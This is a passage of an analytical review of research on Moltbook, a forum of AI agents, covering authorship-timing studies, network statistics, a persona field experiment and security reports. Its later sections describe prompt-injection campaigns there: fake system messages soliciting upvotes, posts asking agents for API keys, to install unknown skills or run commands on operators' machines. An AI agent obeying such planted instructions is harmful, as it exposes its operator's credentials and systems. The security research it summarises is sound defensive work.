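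If the calculation included the outage, many accounts that came back promptly would look irregular because the outage left a gap between their posts. Accounts active only before the shutdown, or only after it, would have no such gap. The early returners would then look more irregular than the rest even if nobody was prompting any of them. This could also help explain why so many accounts looked regular from 3 to 6 February, since a calculation limited to those days leaves out most of the outage. It would not explain the low figure for the days before.

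Li's dates for the shutdown also conflict with other records, which show the site in use on 2 February. Li gives the restart time as 13:25 UTC on 3 February, so the site should have been closed throughout 2 February, whichever of Li's starting dates is right. The archive that Eziz studied is missing comments from 10:37 on 31 January to 04:20 on 2 February, but it contains 38,166 posts from that period. Its comments then resume and continue without a long break until 4 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on 2 February, and one of the agents that Lewis studied made its last post at 00:51 that morning. If the site was accepting posts that day, the accounts that posted in the six hours after 13:25 on 3 February were not the first to return.

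Even if all these problems went away and irregular accounts did come back first, this would show only that their operators were paying attention on 3 February. An operator who checks on an agent every hour will replace a cancelled key sooner than one who has forgotten about the agent, but either may leave the writing to the agent.

### Tracing six viral themes to their first posters

The most widely reported part of Li's study concerns the posts that made Moltbook famous. Li chose six themes, searched for keywords associated with each, found the earliest matching post or comment, and looked up its author's timing class. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown, reasoning that a theme people were pushing would fade when they lost access.

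| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in the theme's share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
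| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and stressed that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. The summary at the start of the longer version says that four of the six began with accounts that had irregular timing. The correct number is three, because the first account to post about hostility to humans had a CoV of 0.88, which Li regards as ambiguous.

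Hostility to humans became the fourth theme classed as human-seeded because Li changed the rule. In the version of 7 February, Li called a theme human-seeded only if its first poster had a CoV above 1.0. In the longer version, a theme also qualifies if its share of posts fell by more than half after the shutdown. Hostility to humans met this new condition, as its share fell from 0.43% to 0.06%.

The absence of autonomous first posters is weak evidence about who starts themes. Only four of the six first posters had a timing class, and only 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous. Four classified accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time, so this result would be unsurprising even if timing had nothing to do with who started a theme.

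The CoV describes an account's whole history. An account with irregular timing can contain posts that the agent wrote unprompted, and the operator of a regular account can still dictate a single post, which may well be the one that goes viral. The earliest post that matches a keyword is also not necessarily the source of a theme. Li's search terms for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and those for hostility included "humans are", which could begin almost any remark about people.

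Li cited the style of the posts to support the verdicts. The first post about consciousness compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which Li considered consistent with careful human composition. The founding post of Crustafarianism announced that 63 seats for prophets remained, which Li saw as showing a human sense of the absurd. Language models easily write both kinds of text, so the style of these posts is weak evidence of human involvement.

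The declines are also hard to interpret. All six themes became less common, including "my human", a phrase every agent had seen in Moltbook's skill file. Li attributes that decline to a disruption in the site's suggestions, not to the loss of human prompting. Other themes could have declined for the same reason. Meanwhile, the forum's membership was changing fast, and advertising rose from 20.1% of posts before the shutdown to 28.0% just after it. A theme's share can fall when other kinds of post multiply, even if accounts post about it as often as before.

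It is still plausible that people started several of these themes. Reporters had already linked some viral posts to operators with products to sell, and Li's timing data add little to that evidence.

### The case for calling authorship ambiguous

Li's study was partly a reply to the Network Contagion Research Institute, which had judged the authorship of Moltbook's early posts "fundamentally ambiguous". The institute found that people could influence the site's content through several channels and that the site's design could not prevent this. Li objected that the institute had treated the difficulty of determining authorship as a conclusion rather than a problem to solve.

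The institute's judgement still stands for individual posts, although the objection is reasonable about what researchers should attempt. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on, and wrote in the earlier version that individual classifications could not be definitively verified. The Institute for Security and Technology also described identities on Moltbook as ambiguous, and blamed weak verification and the mishandling of keys. Neither problem can be detected from the spacing of an account's posts. For example, someone with a stolen key could impersonate an agent and post at the agent's usual times.

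A better test would need accounts whose operators had recorded every prompt, so that researchers could check whether the CoV separates prompted posts from unprompted ones. Li recommends such an experiment.

### Comments that came too fast to type

Timing is more informative when the question is narrower, such as whether a particular account is automated. Lewis studied this question using a public dataset of 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments with timestamps accurate to less than a second. The clearest case was eudaemon_0, which wrote mostly about security and trust between agents.

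Between 29 January and 8 February, eudaemon_0 made 310 posts and 6,224 comments, an average of one comment every two and a half minutes, day and night. Of the gaps between its comments, 48% were under five seconds and 19% were under one second. In one case, comments of 704 and 763 characters appeared less than a millisecond apart, which is too little time for a person to type or paste a comment.

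A person could write comments in advance and have a script send them together, so a single fast pair proves only that a program sent them. This is unlikely for eudaemon_0, because someone would have had to write more than 6,000 comments in eleven days. Lewis also found a case where a person could hardly have written the replies in advance. Three users commented on a post by void_watcher, and about three minutes later the account posted separate, relevant replies to all three within about a second of each other. Software almost certainly both wrote and sent those replies, although an operator could have told it to answer.

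This evidence comes from comments, which Li's method excludes. Excluding them makes sense when looking for a regular schedule, but it also discards some of the strongest evidence of automation. The account Dominus is an example. Li traced the consciousness theme to a post from 28 January about error correction in several fields, and classed its author as irregular and the theme as human-seeded. Lewis's notes mention a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere - Pattern Recognition Across Domains", which is very probably the same one, since the forum had only a handful of posts that evening. On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment.

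If the posts are the same, the account that Li presents as evidence of a human origin was running on software within hours of the post. Li could still be right about the post, because the operator of Dominus could have asked for an essay on error correction in the afternoon and left the agent to comment by itself in the evening. That would produce the same timestamps.

Speed also can't distinguish an agent from a script, since both can send text in bursts. Telling them apart requires reading the comments. On 4 February, another account announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its project. Six minutes later, eudaemon_0 published a denial that responded to the specific claim, which a script with fixed rules would not have managed. Moltbook later suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a test meant to confirm that it was an AI, then reinstated it.

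Lewis says the timing rules out "human puppeteering". It does rule out a person typing the comments one by one, but not an operator deciding what the agent should write about. One line in an agent's standing instructions can shape thousands of comments without affecting when they appear. There is some reason to suspect this kind of influence on eudaemon_0, because its regular work was building a security tool for its operator, and its posts about trust between agents were on much the same subject. The gaps between its comments would be the same whether the operator asked for those posts or the agent took up the theme from its work.

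## Studies of the whole Moltbook network and what they assume about its members

Anyone can download Moltbook's posts and comments through its API. Several groups of researchers have used this data to study the forum as a network, with accounts as points and comments as links between them. Most wanted to know whether AI agents, left to themselves, behave like people on a social network, which they can learn from the data only if the accounts belong to agents.

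The samples grew quickly. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days, when 6,159 accounts wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered twelve days and 15,083 accounts. The largest sample, in the October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), runs to 6 October and contains 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 accounts. Nearly all of these accounts had arrived by the end of July, since *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted 183,565 up to that point.

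### A few busy accounts and many brief ones

Activity on Moltbook is heavy-tailed, meaning most accounts do very little and a few do a lot. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality and is 0 if every account does the same amount and 1 if a single account does everything. Holtz found a Gini of 0.84 for posts and comments together. Price and colleagues found 0.60 for posts, 0.93 for comments and 0.99 for upvotes received, with 97% of upvotes going to the top 1% of accounts. Nearly half of the accounts in their data posted or commented exactly once, which helps explain why the median time between an account's first and last action was 2.48 minutes.

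Thread lengths on human forums are heavy-tailed too. On the curve De Marzo and colleagues fitted to Moltbook's longest threads, a thread ten times as long is about 17 times rarer. Published figures for Reddit imply that it would be five to eight times rarer there. Interest in a Moltbook post fades about as fast as on Twitter. A ten-hour-old post attracts new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

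Voting differs more between Reddit and Moltbook. On Reddit, a thread with ten times as many comments as another has about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible reasons, none of which explained the pattern: downvotes in long threads, upvotes that stop arriving early, the author's standing, and contentious subjects.

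### Many comments, few conversations

Reply depth is the number of steps from a comment back to the post, so a comment on the post has depth 1 and a reply to that comment has depth 2. In Holtz's data, the mean depth was 1.07, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of ten or more when a conversation develops.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same over 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment replied to another. In 91.4% of these threads, the post's author never commented. On Reddit, authors take part in 30 to 40% of their own threads.

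De Marzo and colleagues found a much lower share of flat threads, 13.2%, because they looked only at threads with 25 to 99 comments and had removed posts flooded by spam. The median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data has two commenters, so it has little chance of becoming deep. Their crawler also missed some nested comments, which probably makes their share of flat threads somewhat too high. But even De Marzo and colleagues' longer threads had a median maximum depth of 3, and depth hardly grew with length because extra comments mostly made a thread wider.

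The share of posts that nobody answered depends heavily on the period studied. It was 5.4% in the platform's first days, which Holtz studied, and 59.6% over the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. On 11 and 12 February, for example, accounts published up to 148,897 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000.

Di Ciocco and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a human network, applying the same measures to Moltbook and to Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just let users create their own communities. About 75% of Moltbook's accounts never commented, against 59% of Reddit's. Yet Moltbook had over five times as many comments, because the accounts that did comment wrote an average of about 390 each, against 62 on Reddit. The researchers also recorded who commented on whom within groups of three accounts. Groups in which one account commented on two others and got nothing back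 were much more common on Moltbook, while groups with mutual replies were more common on Reddit. The two sites were at different stages, however, with Reddit growing steadily and Moltbook declining from its launch peak.

### Why reciprocity ranges from 1% to 20%

Reciprocity is the share of links that the other side returns. Four studies of Moltbook give very different values for it, though their figures all fit the same formula:

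reciprocity = 2 × mutual pairs ÷ directed links

The 2 is there because each mutual pair contains two links, one in each direction.

| Study | Period | What a link from A to B means | Links | Mutual pairs | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | A replied to a post or comment by B | 70,145 | 6,899 | 19.7% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | A interacted with B | 1,151,825 | 18,855 | 3.3% |
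| Li | 14 days | A commented on a post by B | 68,207 | 371 | 1.1% |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | A commented directly on a post by B | about 109,000 | about 550 | 1.0% |

(Holtz's mutual pairs, and both counts for Price and colleagues, follow from other totals that they published.)

Suppose A comments on B's post and B replies underneath. Holtz counts a link in each direction, so A and B are a mutual pair. Li counts only A's link to B, as do Price and colleagues, because B has not commented on a post by A. Further replies under B's post would not change that. The lowest figures therefore measure whether accounts comment on each other's posts, and they miss most ordinary conversation. In Holtz's data, about 7,500 comments received a reply, enough to account for most of the 6,899 mutual pairs.

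The definition probably explains most of the gap, but the period matters too. Holtz's data end before the largest bursts of automated commenting, and a program that comments everywhere creates many links that nobody returns. One account in Price and colleagues' data commented on posts by 3,473 others, creating about 3% of all links in the network. No account received comments from more than 423 others, so at least 3,050 of those links went unreturned.

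Some textbooks use a different formula. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) divides the number of mutual pairs by the number of connected pairs, so each mutual pair counts once. This would reduce Holtz's 19.7% to 10.9% and Li's 1.1% to about 0.5%.

These differences make the usual human comparisons unreliable. Li reports that reciprocity on Moltbook is 23 times lower than in human social networks, where it is typically 20 to 30%. But this compares a very narrow kind of link on Moltbook with other kinds of link in human networks. The 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for Twitter, for example, is based on follows, which take one click each. Holtz's figure for Moltbook is nearly as high. Exchange on Moltbook does look one-sided, and the direct comparison with Reddit supports that, but the evidence doesn't justify a precise ratio.

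### How researchers describe Moltbook's members

Some researchers state as fact that every member is an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues begin by calling Moltbook "a social network where every participant is an AI agent", but their own evidence counts against this. They judged the timing of the busiest accounts consistent with "automated scripts, not with agents that read, think, and then post". Li, Li and Zhou (2026) write in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that "there are no human users in the interaction loop" (neither Li is the one who studied timing).

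Other papers make the claim at the start and qualify it near the end. Holtz describes the platform in the abstract as "populated exclusively by AI agents", but acknowledges in the conclusion being unable to "verify that all content originates from autonomous AI agents". De Marzo and colleagues also use the word "exclusively" in their abstract, then acknowledge that the agents' autonomy "cannot be fully verified". They argue that the volume of activity makes direct human control of each interaction implausible. The volume is good evidence that people did not type most of the comments, but scripts can produce just as many. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, and those posts held about half of the comments they had stored.

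Price and colleagues are more careful throughout. They write that whether a person, an agent or a script runs an account "cannot be established from public traces alone", and they avoid claims about intent. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) write that they "cannot independently verify that all accounts are non-human" and limit their conclusions to the text. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026) describes Moltbook as a valuable large testbed but finds only "limited evidence" of autonomy there.

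Later papers don't always reflect these cautions. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research for the view that agents on the site "operate independently". *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), another paper from November, uses 485 Moltbook posts with 12,701 comments as its "All-AI Reference". The comments come from De Marzo and colleagues' published archive. A limit of 60 comments per post keeps very long threads from dominating the sample, but it doesn't help establish who wrote the comments. If people or scripts wrote many of them, the reference is just a sample of one website's text, and its differences from human conversation may have little to do with AI.

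### Searches for accounts under common control

Few researchers have tested whether Moltbook's members are agents. Li classified accounts by the regularity of their posts, and others looked for groups of accounts with a single controller.

In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) searched 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments for what they call puppet accounts. They used four signs: abnormal traffic, bursts of activity, duplicated text and synchronised posting. They found at least one of these signs in 66.1% of accounts.

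They then repeated their network analysis without the suspect accounts. The analysis counted a post's author and everyone who commented on it within an hour-long window as a group. The average group shrank by nearly half, from 9.93 accounts to 5.54. Participation remained very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.78 instead of 0.86. The Gini was 0.21 for Reddit users and 0.37 for people meeting face to face at a conference.

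The 66.1% figure should not be read as the share of fake agents, because a genuine agent may post in bursts, and two unrelated agents may look synchronised if their timers happen to coincide. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) flagged only 13.7% of 27,270 accounts, using different signs: identical text under different names, activity in the same ten-minute periods, numbered variants of a name, and comments on one's own posts. Commenting on one's own posts is weak evidence, since any author who answers a commenter may do it. The clearest case was a command to mint a cryptocurrency token, which appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. But an operator who varied the names, wording and timing could escape all of these checks, so the true share could be higher than 13.7% as well as lower.

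Lu and colleagues also examined whether human involvement changed the network. They found verified X identities for 35.2% of the profiles they examined and took this as evidence of a "substantial human presence". They reported that groups were about as unequal across the platform as in fully autonomous subsets. However, an X identity shows only that an owner has claimed the account, so the comparison can't show what happens when people write the posts.

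### Which findings depend on who the members are

The descriptions of traffic would still be correct if a large share of the accounts were people, scripts or copies of one agent under a single operator. Threads were flat and few links were mutual, whoever wrote the comments. These descriptions are useful to anyone who runs or moderates such a site.

The findings about inequality also hold for accounts but perhaps not for operators. If one operator owns several of the busiest accounts, control of the forum is more concentrated than the figures indicate. Heavy tails are weak evidence about agents in any case because, as Holtz points out, they arise in many kinds of network, including non-social ones.

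Low reciprocity is a fact about the site, but it is weaker evidence that agents don't form relationships. A script that posts the same advertisement under every new post will never hold a conversation, and its links lower the reciprocity of the whole network. An operator can also raise the figure. Someone who ran 28 accounts and had each account comment on a post by each of the others would create 378 mutual pairs, more than the 371 that Li found on the entire forum. The reciprocity Li measured would rise from 1.1% to 2.2%.

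The voting pattern is harder to judge. De Marzo and colleagues call it "a genuine behavioral regularity of AI collectives", but none of their four tests checked what kind of participant wrote the comments. Scripts that comment without voting could produce the pattern if they write a larger share of the comments in long threads. The spam filter removed threads with very repetitive text or very few authors, but varied comments from many scripted accounts would pass. Zerhoudi and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak link between comments and votes: Moltbook's checklist for agents included commenting as a step, while upvoting was at first only a suggestion. If they are right, the pattern would reflect Moltbook's instructions more than any general tendency of AI, even if every member were a genuine agent.

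Li and colleagues' conclusions about socialisation depend most on whether the network's members are AI agents, because they define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that results from sustained interaction in an AI-only society. They found that accounts' posts hardly changed in response to votes or to the accounts they interacted with, and that no account kept its influence for long. They concluded that a large, busy population is not enough to make agents socialise.

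Posts from a script would also change little, because a script doesn't read the replies, and so would posts from a person advertising a token. Many copies of one agent following the same instructions would look like many separate agents that had each failed to adapt. Even genuine agents may change little because OpenClaw's memory files keep so little of what other accounts post. The finding that posts changed little may well be right, but it is evidence about agents only when researchers know that the accounts belong to agents.

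### One operator counted many times

Common statistical tests assume that observations are independent, and a single operator with many accounts breaks this assumption. Suppose 100 accounts comment on a proposal to give agents private channels, and 70 support it. If each account had decided separately and was equally likely to support or oppose the proposal, the chance of at least 70 supporters would be about 1 in 25,000. A researcher would reasonably conclude that agents favour the proposal.

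Now suppose that 40 of the supporters belong to one operator, who wrote the same opinion into all of their instruction files. Each of the other 60 accounts has its own operator, and they are evenly split. There are then only 61 independent opinions, 31 in favour and 30 against, which is no evidence of a preference. Collecting more accounts wouldn't help if the same operator kept adding them.

Cha and Kim encountered a milder form of this problem. They studied when posts speak for AI agents as a group, for example by saying what agents are owed or what threatens them. Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal and regulatory events and 3.0% of posts in a comparison group. When they treated every post as independent, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 0.0001. But one author had written 46% of the claims about legal events. When Cha and Kim accounted for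 correlation between posts by the same author, the probability rose to 0.21, which is too high to rule out chance.

That correction accounts for a single prolific account but not for an operator with several accounts, and Cha and Kim note that "one backend may operate multiple personas". Researchers could instead group claimed accounts by their owner on X, although an owner may have more than one X account. Lu and colleagues found X identities for only 52,723 of the 149,574 profiles they examined, so nearly two thirds could not be grouped this way.

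## Operators behind the accounts: a field experiment and the campaigns of spam and planted instructions

Nobody can tell from Moltbook's public data what instructions an operator gave an agent, so researchers at Columbia University ran agents whose instructions they had written themselves. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, published in May 2026, they placed thirteen OpenClaw agents on the forum for a week and varied the agents' personality files, language models and rules.

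The control agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had a different personality file, SOUL.md. Another four kept the default files but ran on other models. The remaining four had extra rules in AGENTS.md, the file of standing instructions. These rules allowed two of them to act freely and required the other two to check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe. The researchers also varied whether these four kept a memory between sessions. All thirteen agents followed the same checklist when they visited the site.

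The table shows the average length of each agent's posts and comments, how many questions and phrases of disagreement it wrote per 100 sentences, and how many submolts it took part in.

| Agent | What set it apart | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Default files | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: terse | 9 | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality: thorough | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
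| Contrarian | Personality: argues against consensus | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality: adapts to others' tone | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: free to act, memory | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: free to act, no memory | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
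| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, memory | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

The phrases counted as disagreement include "however", "actually" and "but" as well as "I disagree", so a high figure may reflect writing style more than actual dispute.

The personality file made the largest difference. Oracle, whose file included the instruction that one precise sentence beats a paragraph, averaged nine words. Explainer, whose file included instructions to unpack every idea fully, averaged 28 times as many. Averages ranged from 96 to 216 words across the four substitute models and from 66 to 93 across the four sets of rules.

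This was an easy test for the personality files, though, because they contained explicit instructions about the traits that the researchers measured. Oracle was told not to ask questions, and it asked none. Contrarian was told to challenge popular opinions, and it used phrases of disagreement three times as often as the control. The results show that an agent will follow its operator's directions about style through hundreds of sessions. The researchers did not measure opinions, so it is unclear how far those directions determined which opinions the agents expressed.

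The smaller effects are harder to trust. The researchers tested only one agent in each version of the set-up and reported no significance tests, so nobody knows how much two identical agents would have differed. Ghost, for example, had orders to think carefully before joining new submolts, yet it took part in eleven, more than any other agent. The researchers suggest that it could not form habits without a memory. Sentinel, which had the same rules and a memory, fits this explanation because it kept to four submolts. But the two agents that were free to act show the opposite pattern, since Drifter took part in five submolts without a memory and Maverick took part in eight with a memory.

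Differences in the wake-up prompt also weaken comparisons with the control. The control's one-line prompt instructed it to engage according to SOUL.md, and the default version of that file encourages an agent to have opinions and to disagree. The four agents with extra rules had the same SOUL.md, but their prompt directed them to the rules instead. All four used fewer phrases of disagreement than the control, including the two whose rules invited them to take positions, so the difference in prompts may explain this better than the rules do. The agents on other models also had a different prompt from the control.

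Other users had little chance of noticing that one team ran all thirteen accounts from a single server. In one thread the researchers reproduce, their Sonnet and GPT agents discuss memory with each other, and Moltbook labels both accounts as verified. Anyone studying the forum from outside could have counted them as two independent agents.

### Topics that came from Moltbook's own instructions

Agents also received text from the people who ran Moltbook. The skill file suggested subjects for posts, such as something the agent had helped its human with, a tricky problem, or life as an agent. Li searched 226,938 posts for phrases connected with these suggestions and found them in 5,585, or 2.46%. Those posts averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for the rest.

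The 2.46% probably understates the file's influence. Posts using the phrase "my human", which came from the file, made up 17.2% of Li's total before the shutdown in early February. Many agents seem to have picked up the file's vocabulary without writing about the subjects it suggested. The instructions may also have affected where agents posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63.4% of posts went to the general submolt, the only one in the instructions' code examples, although a general section would attract many posts anyway. However, the 2.46% may include posts that the file didn't prompt, because Li's search phrases included "stuck on" and "need advice", which an agent might use anyway.

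The difference in upvotes does not show that agents preferred the suggested subjects. Li found promotional material in only 16.6% of the posts that matched those subjects, compared with 52.5% of the others, so voters may have disliked the advertising. The vote counts are also unreliable. Li's averages imply about 1.9 million upvotes for all the posts in the study, but *Agents in the Wild*, which covers an overlapping period, lists four posts with 2.8 million between them. A post on the forum described a voting flaw that an account could exploit by sending many votes at once.

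### How a post can become an instruction

The language model receives other accounts' posts in the same way as the skill file, as part of one long text that also contains the operator's instructions. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish its operator's sentences from a stranger's.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Someone puts an instruction in a post, and an agent that reads the post may follow it. The possible damage depends on what the operator lets the agent do. An agent that can only post and vote might be tricked into upvoting a post, while one that can read files and run commands could reveal passwords or install harmful software.

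The Institute for Security and Technology considers this risk structural on networks of agents, because one bot's output becomes another bot's input. A person who joins as an agent can therefore show text to other people's agents without contacting their operators. An instruction is just as dangerous when a genuine agent posts it, but open admission made it easy for anyone to plant instructions from as many accounts as they liked.

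Operators can try to protect their agents by giving them written rules. In the Columbia experiment, Ghost and Sentinel had a rule against following instructions embedded in other agents' posts. The researchers did not report whether the rule made any difference.

### Thousands of posts in an afternoon

*When Agents Talk* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, describes harmful posts on Moltbook in detail. The firm collected 228,684 posts published by more than 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February, and used a language model to classify them as benign, toxic, manipulative or malicious.

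The model classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful. About 70% of these fell into the manipulative category, which covers excessive flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. When specialists checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the model's labels most often in this category, and 10a Labs warns that the model may have put too many posts in it. The count of malicious posts, 3,378 or 1.48% of the total, is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed the posts that the model had flagged.

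Some malicious posts imitated system messages to collect votes and followers. Others asked agents for their API keys or urged them to install unknown skills. Still others offered free access to a language model through a stranger's server, which would have let the stranger read everything an agent sent. The most dangerous posts asked agents to run commands on their operators' computers.

10a Labs also identified two campaigns, both on 31 January and both using the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The first was 5,295 posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them within one minute. The second was 1,884 posts containing a fake system message asking agents to upvote and follow. Together, the campaigns made up 3.1% of all posts in the study. The shared accounts suggest a single operator. The speed shows that a program sent the posts, but repeating the same text does not require a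 language model.

10a Labs presents these campaigns as evidence that people can bypass Moltbook's check for agents. But the firm also notes that Moltbook introduced its puzzle only in early February, so there was no such check to bypass on 31 January. The firm separately states that people can get past the puzzle by hand or with a language model, which may be true, but these campaigns are not evidence of it.

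Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, published an often-quoted figure for prompt injection from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula. They examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found instructions aimed at agents in 506, or 2.6%. Thehackerman wrote 60 of the 506, so the Simula and 10a Labs studies partly count the same campaign. If the Simula sample had included all 1,884 posts that 10a Labs later found, the share would have been about 11%. Because one operator could quadruple the percentage in an afternoon, it is a poor guide to how many of Moltbook's members were planting instructions. Comments were similarly concentrated, with one account writing 17 of the 28 that contained commands for agents to run.

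Some higher figures come from much broader measures. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found "action-inducing" language in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. A post needed only one word such as "run" or "should" to qualify, so ordinary advice would often count.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

In the largest known flood, four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4%) in Li's initial dataset, which runs to 5 February. Li could date 118,455 of their comments, and 99.8% of those appeared on 5 February, at an average rate of 82 a minute. These accounts also top the activity table in *Agents in the Wild*, which uses a separate archive and attributes 28% of comments to them.

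Li first concluded that one person controlled all four accounts. Comments from at least two of them appeared on 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds. All four concentrated on new posts with few votes and nearly disappeared from the data after 5 February.

Each of these signs has another possible explanation. Unrelated scripts that answer every new post will also comment within seconds of each other. Sampling may partly explain the disappearance, because Li's later collection favoured posts with many comments, while these accounts had mostly commented on posts that attracted little attention.

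Li also reports evidence against a single controller. Comments by the same account were less alike in meaning for these four accounts, with an average similarity of 0.157 out of a maximum of 1, than for other accounts, which averaged 0.258. Li suggests that several operators may have run the four accounts, or that one operator may have deliberately varied the prompts.

Varied comments are weak evidence of several operators, since one person with a language model can easily produce them. Li's other comparison is more informative. Comments by different accounts in the group had an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as comments by a single account. If each of the four accounts had its own operator with different instructions, its comments should resemble each other more than they resemble the other accounts' comments. The result therefore fits a common source, although comments on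 many unrelated subjects would also have low similarity both within and between accounts.

SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan also published three of the four posts that together received 2.8 million upvotes. The three were titled "Awakening to Autonomy", "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" and, in Chinese, "Path to Autonomy". Each had more than 585,000 upvotes, although the archive contains only 27,269 agents. The three accounts published similar posts with implausible scores and flooded the forum on the same day, so the same person or team probably controlled them. The case for WinWard is weaker because it rests on the comments alone.

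It is unclear whether the four accounts were agents or scripts. *Agents in the Wild* found that 51.2% of comments on the forum were exact copies of templates, but these accounts' comments varied, which suggests that a language model wrote them. If so, the flood may have come from agents.

A flood can help an operator by making a post look popular. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for posts that several accounts had commented or voted on at almost the same time. These posts had about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without such a burst. Part of the difference may be the interactions that make up the burst, and the researchers do not claim that the bursts caused all the extra attention.

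### What agents did with the planted instructions

Counts of malicious posts measure attempts, and most of the studies could not observe whether any agent obeyed the posts. 10a Labs did not try to measure the consequences. Manik and Wang did not know whether agents carried out the instructions they read. The abstract Simula published with its report calls manipulation between AIs "both effective and scalable", but the report describes only what an agent "could" do after reading such a post.

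*Agents in the Wild* classed 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, meaning that they contained warnings or reports. Another 17% discussed the post philosophically. The study relied on keywords to classify replies, and a reply that agrees with an instruction does not prove that its author carried it out or was an agent.

The same study found 572 pieces of text that looked like API keys, from 101 accounts. Some may have been working keys, but others could have been examples, made-up strings or keys that no longer worked. The study did not show that anyone had used them.

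There is better evidence that posts can lead agents to act. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security company Zenity Labs, reports that the company's posts on Moltbook drew visits to a harmless link from more than 1,000 internet addresses in less than a week. Zenity Labs counts each address as an agent, which probably overcounts them, because one agent can use several addresses and people or other programs can open a public link. Still, many of the visitors were likely agents. However, agents largely ignored simple planted commands in the company's laboratory tests, and opening a link is much less serious than handing over a key.

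Planted instructions could do more damage if agents passed them on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) traces a post that asked agents to write in a particular submolt and repeat the invitation in all their later posts. Seven accounts that posted nearly in sync, probably under one person's control, produced most of the resulting traffic. A few other agents followed the instruction, but the researchers found no sign that anyone copied it from them. The other activity soon ended after the seven accounts stopped. Zenity Labs did see other accounts publish variations of its posts, but it did not establish how they had found the text.

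An agent's resistance to planted instructions also depends on the model its operator has chosen. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a November study of the software site GitHub, collected 43 real attacks and replayed them against five current models with simulated tools. The attacks failed against four of the models, but the smallest model complied with eight, seven fully and one partly. The attacks targeted programming agents, and agents on Moltbook in February ran on older models, so the success rate there may have been quite different.

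None of these studies documents a Moltbook post that led to a stolen key or a compromised computer. Such cases may have gone unreported, since an operator might never notice that a post was the cause. The best-documented damage was to the forum itself. Zenity Labs found that cryptocurrency spam pushed an ordinary post out of the fifteen newest posts in under a minute, so an agent that checked the site every half hour would almost certainly miss it.

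### Why confirming that a poster is an agent would not stop spam

If Moltbook could be certain that an agent had sent every post, simple scripts like the one behind "Karma for Karma" would no longer work, and spam would cost more because each post would need a language model. But the operator could still have a real agent publish the same slogan and, as Zenity Labs points out, schedule such posts at regular intervals.

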